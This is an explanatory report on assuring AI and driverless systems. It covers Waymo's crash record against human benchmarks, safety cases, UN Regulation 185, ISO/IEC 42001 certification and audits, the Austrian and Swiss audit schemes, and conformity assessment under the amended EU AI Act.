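The intervals in Waymo's two rows are calculated from its crash counts. Waymo had about 183 injury crashes, compared with 1,024 expected at the human rate, and 3 serious ones, compared with 58 expected. The calculation treats the human rate as exact, so the real uncertainty is larger.

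Two groups of researchers using different methods found large reductions in crashes, although both relied on mileage figures from Waymo. The results vary by city and type of crash. Teoh and colleagues found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 3% more in Austin, where Waymo had just two crashes. They found no clear difference in crashes with cyclists, but they had only three to analyze. Waymo's longer record has 86% fewer cyclist injury crashes than the human benchmark. Neither comparison establishes much about deaths. At the human rate, 50 million miles would produce about one fatal crash, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would have roughly a one-in-three chance of having none.

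The main objection is that the human baseline is far too low, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones (Streetsblog USA, 2026). Teoh and colleagues agree that beating this average does not make a car "safe". Waymo replies that the average is the right baseline for measuring the effect on today's roads, and that nobody has the mileage data to calculate a local crash rate for sober drivers. On the IIHS figures, careful drivers would need an injury-crash rate less than a fifth of the average to match Waymo. Some may manage this, but it is a much harder standard to meet than the objection suggests.

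*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes a stricter rule, "positive risk balance", under which a driverless vehicle must cause fewer injuries and deaths than a state-of-the-art vehicle with a human driver. Waymo's insurance data partly address this rule, because the reduction in bodily-injury claims falls only from 92% to 90% when the comparison is with vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021.

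Another objection is that almost half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so fewer people could get hurt. This probably explains part of the fall in injuries, but airbags deploy in an empty Waymo too, and crashes in which any airbag deployed were also 82% less frequent. About 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and Teoh and colleagues could not adjust for this because they had no mileage by speed limit. Waymo does adjust its own benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars use only urban roads that the company has already mapped, so the results are weak evidence of how they would perform in a new city with heavy snow.

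The greatest limitation of these totals for a release decision is that they combine many versions of the software, so they would not show a fault in next month's version. They are better evidence for Waymo's review process, which has apparently approved a series of safe releases, than for any particular new release. They are also evidence only about Waymo. Cruise, a rival that stopped driverless operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, published no comparable mileage, so Teoh and colleagues could count its crashes but not calculate a crash rate.

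### The UN regulation on automated driving

A UN forum has made the safety case part of international vehicle rules. On 24 June 2026 it adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The regulation, number 185, covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs regulatory database). It takes effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

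Manufacturers must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk. They need a safety case for the vehicle and a safety management system, which is the company's set of procedures for finding and controlling hazards. A parallel Global Technical Regulation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads. It also requires manufacturers to monitor and report on the vehicles after deployment.

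Neither text depends mainly on a driving test with a pass mark. Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, also notes that there is no single performance threshold. This approach makes sense because no short test could reveal the technology's rare failures, but it demands a lot of the officials who read the safety cases. Two national authorities could examine the same argument and disagree about whether the remaining risk is reasonable. A working group has been drafting guidance on how to interpret the rules, partly to make the authorities' decisions more consistent.

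Earlier rules had already left the meaning of "unreasonable" unclear. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) examined an older UN regulation and an EU one, both of which use human driving as the baseline for acceptable risk, and found that they left unclear how to deal with anything beyond net accident statistics. For example, a fleet could halve total injuries while injuring more cyclists, and comparing totals would not settle whether that was acceptable.

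### Arguing for a conclusion already reached

The people who write a safety case usually work for the company that wants to release the system, and their task is to argue that it is safe. Critics say this encourages them to collect supporting evidence and stop looking once they have enough. This happened with the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft, one of which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official review in 2009 found that those preparing the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for decades. They had missed the hazard that probably caused the fire.

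One reply is independent review. Favarò and colleagues explain that at Waymo, certified safety experts who did not develop or run the release process write the safety case. The owners of the methods check it for accuracy, and another reviewer looks for bias. All of them are internal, so the arrangement protects better against authors' attachment to their own work than against company-wide pressure to launch on time. An outside assessor is less exposed to that pressure but may depend on the company for both the fee and the evidence.

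Reviewers should be asked to find a defeater for each sub-claim, meaning a reason to doubt it. This prompts them to look for conditions the case may have overlooked, such as night shifts, whereas asking whether the case is convincing invites agreement. The safety case can then list each defeater with the evidence that answers it, or mark it as unanswered. If no defeaters are left unanswered, the case may be excellent, or its reviewers may not have tried very hard, so the record should include who looked and for how long.

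Authors can also state how confident they are in each sub-claim. If a top claim depends on five sub-claims and the team is 95% sure of each, the chance that all five are true is 77% if they are independent, and could be as low as 75% if they aren't. A board could miss this if the safety case gave no numbers. The percentages are judgements and may be too optimistic. They are most useful for showing which sub-claim needs more evidence.

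The best protection is to record a prediction that later events could contradict. Before release, the team writes down the crash rate it expects, with an interval, and later compares it with the actual rate. A team whose predictions are repeatedly too low has good reason to distrust its next safety case. Waymo makes such comparisons internally. Outsiders can see that its cars crash less often than human drivers, but without the predictions they cannot tell how accurately its reviewers estimated the risk.

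## How standards, auditors and accreditation produce a certificate

A hospital that wants to buy a sepsis alert can rarely inspect the provider's safety case or repeat its tests. It can instead ask for a certificate, an independent body's statement that the provider or its product meets a standard. How much the hospital learns from the certificate depends on what the standard requires, how the auditor checked it, and whether anyone checks the auditor.

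### From committee to certificate

Several organisations contribute to a certificate, and each has its own source of money.

| Step | What happens | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | A committee of experts agrees on requirements or methods | Mostly the experts' employers; users then buy copies |
| Scheme | A scheme owner decides what to assess, turns the requirements into checkable criteria and sets the audit rules | The scheme owner, sometimes with public money |
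| Audit | An auditor reads documents, interviews staff and examines samples of records | The organisation under audit pays the certification body, which pays the auditor |
| Decision | Someone at the certification body who did not carry out the audit reviews the report | The same fee covers this |
| Accreditation | An accreditation body checks the certification body | The certification body |

The hospital relies on the result but pays for none of it directly, and it has no say in who does the audit.

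Accreditation is meant to make up for this. UKAS, the United Kingdom's accreditation body, says accreditation confirms that a certifier is competent, impartial and consistent. Sigman, who works for the audit firm Schellman, explains in *ISO 42001* (2025) that the accreditation body reviews the certifier's procedures, watches it carry out an audit, and repeats the process every year. Accreditation bodies also evaluate one another, so that a certificate from one country is recognized in others.

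Accreditation is usually voluntary, and a company can sell AI certificates without it. Sigman recalls that one organisation claimed to hold the first certificate for the international standard on AI management before the standard's final draft had come out. BSI (2025), the British standards body, warned of a "wild west" of unchecked competitors when it announced its own accreditation for AI audits in the reposted release *BSI first to gain UKAS and RvA accreditation to certify ISO/IEC 42001*. BSI stands to gain from this warning, but a buyer can easily check whether a certifier is accredited for the standard in question.

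### Standards for terms, tests, products and management

ISO and IEC, the two international bodies behind most AI standards, had published 44 of them through their joint AI committee by July 2026 and were working on 48 more, according to Portail Qualité. The standards serve different purposes, and some cannot be the basis for a certificate.

A terminology standard, such as ISO/IEC 22989, defines words so that a buyer and a provider mean the same thing by "AI system". A test-method standard, such as the ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks, describes how to measure something. That series leaves the provider to decide how much robustness is enough, so a provider can follow it and still have a fragile model. A product standard sets requirements for a product. A standard for hair dryers, for example, can limit how hot the casing gets, which a laboratory can measure. Such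 limits are hard to write for AI, and even UL 4600 leaves the developer to set the figures.

A management-system standard sets requirements for an organisation. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the main one for AI. According to CEPA, a think tank, it requires an organisation to assign responsibility, assess risks, document its decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. ISO wrote the standard with IEC but does not inspect companies or award certificates, so an "ISO-certified" company has been certified by another body.

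### An ISO/IEC 42001 audit

If the company that makes the sepsis alert wants a certificate, it first chooses the scope, which can be the whole company or a few products. It then selects controls, such as impact assessments and rules for managing data, from a list of 38, according to Sigman.

LRQA's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Audit process* describes one certifier's next steps. Stage 1 usually takes two days. The auditor reads the company's AI policy, its risk assessment and the document that records which controls it applies, and interviews senior managers. This shows whether the system is ready for a full audit. A second person at LRQA reviews the stage 1 results before stage 2 can go ahead.

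In stage 2, which Sigman says typically lasts one to three weeks, the auditors check whether staff do what the documents describe. If the sepsis company's rules require a risk assessment before every change to the model, an auditor might pick ten recent changes and ask to see the assessment for each. The company must have completed at least one internal audit and one management review before stage 2.

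LRQA grades each problem. A major nonconformity means that part of the management system is missing or has failed, or that the evidence raises serious doubt about whether the company can meet its policy or the law. If the sepsis company had never assessed any risks, that would be major. One missing risk assessment out of ten would probably be minor, meaning a weakness that has not yet done significant damage. The auditor can recommend a certificate if there are no major nonconformities and the company has said how it will correct the minor ones, even if it has not finished correcting them. A major nonconformity delays the certificate until a follow-up audit.

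The auditor's recommendation then goes to an independent reviewer at LRQA's office. The certificate lasts three years, during which LRQA normally makes surveillance visits every six months and Schellman every twelve. If LRQA finds a major nonconformity during a visit, it normally returns within three months, and the company could eventually lose its certificate.

LRQA warns its clients that sampling can miss problems. Suppose the sepsis company made 200 changes and skipped the risk assessment for 10 of them. An auditor who checks 10 changes at random has about a 59% chance of missing every skipped assessment.

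### What the certificate covers

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how an organisation manages AI, not how well any model performs. ERM CVS's *ISO 42001 Certification Artificial Intelligence Management System*, a sales page from another certifier, states that the certificate "does not guarantee specific AI performance outcomes". The auditor would ask the sepsis company whether it sets pass marks, tests against them and acts on the results. If the company carefully documented its decision to count a case as sepsis whenever the hospital billed it as sepsis, it might well pass the audit and still sell a model that misses two-thirds of cases.

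The certificate still has some value to a hospital. A company that records its decisions can answer questions about them, and one that handles incidents properly should fix a faulty model sooner. But a hospital has to look elsewhere to find out how many cases the alert will catch.

### The rules for certifiers

ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems. ISO published it in July 2025 as a supplement to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems (ISO, 2025).

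Much of the final draft (ISO/IEC, 2025) deals with conflicts of interest. A certifier may not advise its certification clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not carry out their internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection". It may teach public courses if they contain only generic information, and it may check whether a client is ready for an audit.

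The draft also requires competence in AI methods, the relevant law and the client's line of business. One person rarely has all three, so a certifier can build a team. For the sepsis alert, it might pair an auditor who understands prediction models with one who knows hospitals. The reviewer who makes the final decision also needs relevant knowledge, because a reviewer who cannot follow the report can only check that it is complete.

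Audit time depends partly on how many people work on the client's AI systems, with adjustments for other factors. Without those adjustments, a team of five whose model screens a million patients would get a very short audit. Certifiers must carry insurance or equivalent cover in proportion to their clients' revenue. This cover applies to failures in certifying the management system and excludes product liability, so it is not meant to compensate a patient harmed by a certified company's model.

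### Certifying the AI system itself

ISO and IEC are also working on ISO/IEC 42007, guidance for people who design schemes to assess AI systems. In autumn 2026 it was still a draft, which ISO listed as open for comment by its members. DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026) gives 3 November as the end of the German consultation.

ISO/IEC's *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes* (2024), an early working draft, includes notes on its drafters' disagreements. Some thought the strongest evidence would combine a certificate for the AI system with one for the organisation behind it. Others objected to relying on management systems, because each organisation sets its own objectives and assesses its own risks, and may aim lower than the public would accept. This objection is sound and applies to every ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. It is weaker when the two certificates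 are combined, because a certifier that tests the system can notice when the organisation's targets are too low.

The drafters also listed 25 properties that a scheme could assess, from accuracy to verifiability. Some commenters feared that evaluating them all would take too long. The drafters replied that each scheme could choose a few, and that they themselves would probably drop any property nobody could describe in a way an assessor could check. A scheme may therefore leave out an important property because it is hard to measure. ISO/IEC 42007 also does not define how to describe the AI system under assessment, according to a proposal on BSI's website for a follow-on standard. Without an agreed description, one certifier could include the nurse's screen in the "sepsis alert" while another included only the model.

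### The Austrian audit catalogue

The certifier TÜV Austria and researchers at Johannes Kepler University Linz wrote a catalogue of about 200 requirements for assessing AI systems, presented in *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021). The catalogue covers secure software development, the model and its data, and ethics and data protection. The worst harm a failure could cause determines a system's criticality level, and the system must meet every requirement for that level and the levels below it.

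| Level | Harm if the system fails | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No injury, loss of confidential data, or ethical or privacy concern | Competent development that meets basic requirements |
| 2 | Limited, temporary injury, or a temporary loss of non-critical services | Development to industry standards and current best practice |
| 3 | Death or lifelong impairment, environmental damage or severe financial loss | Great care, and safety measures beyond ordinary best practice |
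| 4 | Many deaths, permanent environmental damage or the collapse of the organisation | The same, plus formal validation of every component |

When Winter and colleagues published the catalogue, certification was available only at levels 1 and 2, and only for models trained on labeled examples. A sepsis alert would be at level 3 because a missed case can be fatal, so the scheme excluded the systems for which patients most need outside scrutiny. The team thought higher levels needed more research and field experience.

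One mandatory requirement, marked "crit.", applies from level 1 upwards: the developer must set aside test data and evaluate the model on them only after development. The auditor needs evidence that the data are representative, that nobody used them during development, and that the model's score meets the minimum defined for the task.

Winter and colleagues describe a mistake this should catch. Several research papers reported near-perfect predictions of premature birth from recordings of electrical activity in the womb. Premature births were rare in the data, so the researchers added extra examples of them, a technique called oversampling, but they did this before separating the training data from the test data.

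Suppose a developer makes seven copies of each recording of a premature birth, then puts a random 20% of all recordings in the test set. If one copy is in the test set, the chance that the other six are too is 0.2⁶, or about 1 in 16,000. Almost every recording of a premature birth in the test set therefore has an identical copy in the training data, and the model can score well by memorising it.

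An auditor who reads the data-processing code would see that the copying comes before the split. This would fail a mandatory requirement, so the developer would get no certificate, however good the model's score. To pass, the developer would have to split the original recordings first, copy only those in the training set, then retrain and retest the model. The auditor could also miss the mistake, because wrong splits are hard to spot in huge datasets and Winter and colleagues rely on a qualitative check. Level 2 gives a second chance to catch it, because the model must pass a field test on entirely new data, and a model that has memorised its test set would probably do badly.

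Another strength of the field test is that domain experts and auditors specify the performance requirements the model has to meet, so the provider does not set the pass mark alone. This goes further than ISO/IEC 42001, the draft European standard on risk management or UL 4600. From level 3, an independent party would also have to supervise the test.

The catalogue assumes, however, that there will be no distribution shift between testing and use. Winter and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold for systems such as driverless cars. The certificate also covers a fixed model, so even a small update requires a follow-up audit. It lasts three years, with yearly monitoring.

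### The Swiss scheme and its pilots

*AI Assessment in Practice*, by Forster, Schilling and colleagues, describes a scheme that Swiss researchers developed with the certifier CertX, with partial funding from Switzerland's innovation agency. The researchers analysed 38 laws, standards and guidance documents and turned them into objectives. Each objective has one or more "means of compliance", which can be procedures, documents or technical tests.

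The scheme has 139 objectives and 260 means of compliance. Human oversight accounts for 62 of the objectives and safety for 2, so the number of objectives for a subject is a poor measure of its importance. The counts also change between versions, with the means of compliance for reliability falling from 156 in an earlier version to 105 in the later one. Fairness and data privacy have yet to be added.

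One objective requires the applicant to choose suitable performance metrics for each task, justify that choice, and state the expected performance on the training, validation and test data. For the sepsis alert, a certifier could reject plain accuracy as unsuitable, but the objective sets no minimum sensitivity. A provider that expected to catch 40% of cases and justified its metrics well could meet the objective.

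Technical tests can supply harder evidence than a client's report. Forster and colleagues considered 95 methods for testing models and selected 50 to try out. They also built software that reruns the tests whenever the model's code or data change, which a certifier could use on a client's model.

They piloted the methods on two systems, one that classifies skin lesions and one that detects vehicles on construction sites. They conclude that the pilots show the scheme is effective. But the paper reports no scores, faults or verdicts for either system, so the pilots mainly show that engineers can run the process on two kinds of image data. A more informative pilot would give auditors several systems with deliberate faults, such as copied test cases, and report how many they found.

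### Vague criteria

These schemes often use words such as "appropriate", "adequate" and "suitable", which two auditors could interpret differently. Defenders reply that precise rules would soon be outdated. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, an AI video company, told CEPA that "rigid, prescriptive regimes" struggle to keep up with the technology, and that standards gave his company structure.

Flexible wording is reasonable if competent auditors apply it consistently. Certifiers could measure consistency by having two teams audit the same system separately. Publishing the guidance that auditors follow would also help. TÜV Austria publishes its requirements but keeps its notes for auditors confidential. This makes it harder for applicants to tailor their answers to the notes, but it also prevents outsiders from judging how strict the audit is.

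### Auditors paid by the organisations they audit

A certifier that fails too many clients may lose them to a more lenient one. Clients can also move an existing certificate to another certifier, although one certifier, ERM CVS, says it reviews the audit history first.

Auditors can become unreliable when the companies they audit choose and pay them, as an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013 by the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues, showed. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then cut their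 pollution. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment did not isolate the effect of payment. An AI audit also involves more judgement than a pollution reading, which would make a lenient verdict harder to detect.

In *Delve* (2026), the anonymous writer deepdelver accused the compliance company Delve of faking evidence and writing conclusions for auditors to sign. The accusations, which are unproven, concern ISO 27001, the standard for managing information security, and SOC 2, a type of report on a company's data controls. They do not involve ISO/IEC 42001, but certifiers audit both ISO standards under the same general rules. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) points out that companies may face the legal consequences if the certificates they relied on are flawed.

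Accreditation and the bans in ISO/IEC 42006 only partly address certifiers' conflicts of interest. The bans prevent some conflicts, such as a certifier auditing a system it helped to design, but others remain. On its *ISO/IEC 42001* page, BSI offers the standard, training, a pre-certification assessment and the certificate itself. Even where the rules allow this combination, BSI earns more if more companies seek certification. An accreditation body can withdraw a certifier's accreditation, but it sees only some of the audits and is paid by the certifiers it checks. Assigning certifiers to companies at random and paying them centrally would address the conflict more directly, and a regulator or a group of large buyers could arrange both.

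### Narrow scope and marketing

A company can have a small part of its work certified and advertise the certificate as if it covered everything. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in November 2024 that covered four services. A year later it publicised a surveillance audit "with no findings" as a sign of its commitment to responsible AI. AWS named the services, so a careful reader was not misled. But the auditors had only sampled how AWS manages those services and had not established that their outputs are reliable.

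ERM CVS defends narrow scopes as a proportionate start for organisations new to managing AI. Commercial motives can also be useful, because few companies would pay for a voluntary audit that gave them no advantage over competitors. Sigman notes that Microsoft requires the certificate from some suppliers with high-risk uses of AI. A buyer with that much influence can insist that the scope include the product it is buying, and can ask the supplier for the audit report, which LRQA does not normally release without the client's permission.

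### Whether certified organisations have fewer failures

Certifiers could make a much stronger case for certification if they could show that certified organisations have fewer failures. ERM CVS lists trust, competitive position and board oversight among the benefits of ISO/IEC 42001, but gives no failure rates. Neither Winter and colleagues nor Forster and colleagues compare certified systems with uncertified ones.

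David Levine and Michael Toffel (2010) compared Californian companies that adopted ISO 9001, a much older standard for quality management, with similar companies that did not. The adopters were more likely to stay in business, and their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not fall. This suggests a modest benefit at best for safety at work, and it may not carry over to errors by AI models.

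Measuring whether certification reduces AI failures would be difficult because careful companies are probably more likely to seek it, and they might have fewer failures even if the audit changed nothing. The study would also need many companies. If 10% of uncertified companies had a serious AI failure each year and certification cut that to 7%, researchers would need about 1,350 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year. Every company would also have to report its failures, and certified companies might report more of them because the standard requires them to keep records.

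## Showing conformity under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk AI system goes on sale, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 certification is voluntary. For many systems, the company may carry out the assessment itself. The requirements apply from 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's own list, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. A July 2026 amendment, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), officially Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, set both dates. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in the text of the Act.

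### Classifying a hiring system

Suppose a software company sells a tool that reads job applications and gives each applicant a score, which employers use to decide whom to interview. The Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes systems for filtering applications and evaluating candidates.

The Act exempts some systems on the list that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task such as converting résumés to a common format. But the exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, which means using software to evaluate someone's personal characteristics, such as their likely performance at work. The company's tool does this when it scores applicants, so it is high-risk.

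A company that claims the exemption must write down its reasons before the system goes on sale and register the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendment kept the registration requirement but shortened the form.

An employer can also become a provider by accident. If it sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants, it has changed the system's purpose to a high-risk one, and the provider's duties pass to the employer. Under the European Union's amended text, the chatbot's original provider must then hand over documentation, explain known failures and give access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. One sentence in the terms of use could therefore leave the employer with all the duties and little of the information it needs to meet them.

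### What the company has to show

Articles 9 to 15 set the requirements for the system itself.

| Article | What the Act requires | What the hiring company might produce |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Finding and reducing risks to health, safety and rights; tests against thresholds set beforehand | A limit on how often the tool gives qualified applicants a low score |
| 10, data | Relevant and sufficiently representative data; checks for bias | An analysis of whose applications trained the tool, and who decided which applicants were good |
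| 11, technical documentation | A file that shows how the system meets the requirements | The design, data sources and signed test reports |
| 12, logs | Automatic records of events | The time, software version and score for each application |
| 13, information for deployers | Instructions that state the system's purpose, accuracy and limits | A warning that the company has not tested the tool on applications in Polish |
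| 14, human oversight | A design that lets people understand, override and stop the system | A screen on which a recruiter can question and change a score |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | An "appropriate" level of each | Error rates; tests with reworded résumés and with hidden instructions to the model |

To check whether the tool underrates applicants from ethnic minorities, the company needs to know applicants' ethnicity, but EU data protection law restricts the use of such data. The amended Act lets a provider use them in exceptional cases, if synthetic, anonymised or other data would not be enough. The company must limit who sees the data, share them with nobody else and delete them once it has corrected the bias. The amendment also lets deployers use such data under the same conditions, so an employer could check the tool on its own applicants, though the amendment does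 not require it to.

Article 17 also requires the company to have a quality management system, meaning written procedures for design, testing, data, incidents and other compliance work. Small and medium-sized companies may document their systems using a simplified form, and the amendment extends this option to somewhat larger companies.

### From self-assessment to the CE mark

For a hiring tool, the company carries out the conformity assessment without outside involvement. It confirms that its quality management system meets Article 17, checks the technical documentation against the requirements for the system, and makes sure that its design process and its plan for monitoring the tool after release match the documentation.

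The company then signs an EU declaration of conformity, in which it states that the tool meets the Act and takes responsibility for that claim. It adds the CE mark, in digital form for software, and registers the tool in the EU database, where the public can read the declaration and the instructions for use. The company may sell the tool only after completing these steps, and it must keep the declaration and the technical documentation for ten years.

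Authorities can check the company's work later. They can demand the documentation, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies.

The CE mark on a hiring tool means that the provider has declared its own product compliant, though an employer could easily mistake it for official approval. If an outside body helped assess a product, that body's identification number appears beside the mark.

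### When an outside body has to take part

Notified bodies are outside assessors that EU member states designate to carry out conformity assessments. Whether a provider needs one depends on the type of system.

| | Hiring tool | Face recognition in public places | Sepsis alert sold as a medical device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why it is high-risk | Its use is on the Act's list | Its use is on the Act's list | Medical device law requires an outside assessment |
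| Who assesses it | The provider | A notified body, unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | A notified body, as part of the assessment of the device |
| Applies from | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the Commission's request to support an EU law. Providers of biometric systems may assess their own systems only if they have fully followed harmonised standards, or specifications from the Commission, that cover the requirements. Most of the standards are unfinished, so these providers cannot assess their own systems at present. If that is still true in December 2027, they will all need a notified body to do the assessment, or a public authority if the user is the police or an immigration service.

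The notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation. It can ask for the training data and run its own tests, and as a last resort it can inspect the model's parameters. Its certificate for a biometric system lasts at most four years.

The amendment introduced codes that limit what each notified body may assess. To assess face recognition, a body might need the code for remote biometric identification and the one for AI that processes images and video. Another code covers emerging technologies, including agents. No code covers hiring tools, because they don't need a notified body.

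The Commission's AI Office takes over assessing some systems that need an outside check, mainly where one company makes both the system and the general-purpose model behind it. The office must assign the work to a notified body, which acts for the Commission, but the provider pays that body directly. This partly remedies the conflict of interest that the Gujarat pollution experiment exposed, because the auditor no longer depends on the provider to get the work.

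Manufacturers of regulated products that contain AI follow the conformity assessment procedure in the product's own law. A notified body that already assesses medical devices can check the AI requirements at the same time, if its existing designation covered certain conditions such as independence and competence. It must apply for designation under the AI Act by late January 2028. Some product laws, including the one for toys, let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. Manufacturers can still do this when a product contains AI, provided they have also followed harmonised standards or common specifications for all the AI requirements.

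The amendment largely removes machinery from the AI Act. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. It also has until 2 August 2027 to specify where other product laws already give equal protection, so that manufacturers need not meet the same requirement twice.

### Presumption of conformity

Once the European Commission has cited a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity. The Commission explains that this shifts the burden of proof, so an authority that doubts the system has to show that the system breaks the law. A provider that does not follow the standard can still comply, but it has to explain and defend its own solution.

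EN 18286, the standard on quality management, is the first standard the Commission has cited for the AI Act. The Commission cited it on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

The presumption of conformity applies only to the legal requirements that a standard covers, as the European Commission specified when it requested the standards. Annex ZA of EN 18286 sets out how the standard's clauses relate to the Act. The standard is aimed at Article 17, so it gives the hiring company no presumption that its training data are representative or that its scores are accurate enough. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* describes the standard as also addressing data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. But like ISO/IEC 42001, EN 18286 covers the company's procedures, not how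 well the system performs.

The standard also defines quality narrowly. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reproduces part of the October 2025 draft, in which quality can be understood as compliance with the Act's requirements for providers. The draft includes clauses on testing, suppliers, changes to the system and incident reports. Its annex on consulting people about their fundamental rights is only guidance.

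An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives no presumption of conformity with the Act. The European Commission rejected the standard for Article 17 because its concept of risk and its aim were too different from the Act's. ISO's management standards generally treat risk as uncertainty about an organisation's own objectives, whereas the Act is concerned with harm to other people. For example, a hiring tool can reject qualified applicants without interfering with any objective of the company that sells it.

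The presumption can also end, because the Commission can restrict or withdraw the citation of a standard if a member state or the European Parliament formally objects that the standard falls short of the law. The presumption covers only the AI Act, so a rejected applicant can still sue the employer for discrimination.

### The missing standards and what providers can do without them

The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, and EN 18286 covers one of them. The risk management standard is still a draft. The cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, was also a draft when Slovenia's standards body issued it in July 2026. The other seven areas are data, logs, information for deployers, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and conformity assessment.

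CEN and CENELEC have renumbered the prEN 18229 series, which can make references to the drafts confusing. Accuracy is now Part 4, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, but some lists still put accuracy and robustness together in Part 2. Providers should therefore check a draft's title and date as well as its number.

Getting the remaining drafts cited may not be simple. Commission officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems, including with the level of technical detail. Their checklist includes reproducible tests and wording that leaves "no room for arbitrary choices". The risk management draft lets each provider decide what risk is acceptable, which may be hard to reconcile with that criterion.

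The hiring company doesn't have to wait for the harmonised standards, because they are voluntary. It can work directly from Articles 9 to 15 and describe in its technical documentation how it has met each one. The draft standards and the Spanish agency's guides are reasonable starting points, although the final standards may differ. The company can also apply to a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which it develops and tests the tool under an authority's supervision. Each member state must have one running by 2 August 2027, only four months before the rules for hiring tools apply.

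If standards are late or inadequate, the Commission can write common specifications, and providers that follow them get the same presumption of conformity. In reply to an inquiry the Ombudsman opened in September 2025, the Commission wrote that it had no plans to do so at that stage. It preferred to support the standards committee and perhaps fill gaps with guidance, and would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory. Guidance would help the hiring company understand the law but would not shift the burden of proof. It would help providers of biometric systems even less, because it would not entitle them to assess their own conformity.

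### The complaint about closed committees

The Ombudsman's inquiry began with a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. The group argued that a few large companies dominate the committee writing the AI standards, and that the public cannot find out whom its members work for. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, make the minutes and working documents public, and improve the balance of interests.

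The group bases its legal argument on two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice. In 2016 the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in 2024 it found an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The group reasons that if a standard is law, the public should be able to see who drafts it.

The Commission replied that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so the rulings do not cover drafts or minutes. This may well be legally correct, but it doesn't answer the complaint about influence, because the drafting is finished by the time a standard is cited. Anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, but only after the committee has agreed on the text to send out.

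The Commission argued that people who build the technology are needed to write technical standards, and that companies will be the standards' main users. It also cited a March 2025 survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. But "independents" may include consultants with corporate clients, and the complaint was partly about consultants who don't disclose their clients. A headcount also doesn't show who has the time to write the standards. The Commission acknowledged that taking part is still hard for civil society groups, although EU grants cover most of their costs. The European Trade Union Confederation, for example, receives about €366,000 a year for its work on standards of all kinds.

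The Commission could not supply affiliations because it did not have them. The committee's online platform lists only the national standards body that appointed each expert, and the code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's affiliations. The Commission also declined to apply the rules for its own expert groups, because a ban on conflicts of interest would exclude every company that provides AI systems. That objection to a ban is fair, but publishing affiliations would not exclude anyone. The European Ombudsman asked for more openness in November 2026, 14 months after the inquiry opened.

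The Commission had argued that disclosing the bodies' working documents would harm their commercial interests, but it accepted that it must disclose standards that are part of EU law. Since October, these should include EN 18286, so a small company or a job applicant should be able to request it.

### Whether the delay was justified

The amendment postponed the requirements for hiring tools by 16 months from their original date of 2 August 2026, and those for regulated products by a year. The EU said it did this because standards and guidance were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities, so companies faced higher costs than expected.

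The evidence for the first reason is strong. The Commission cited the first standard ten weeks after the original date, so no provider could have relied on a presumption of conformity on that date. Providers of biometric systems also could not have assessed themselves, and would have needed notified bodies that few countries were ready to designate. Companies that wrote their own procedures before the standards appeared might have had to redo them.

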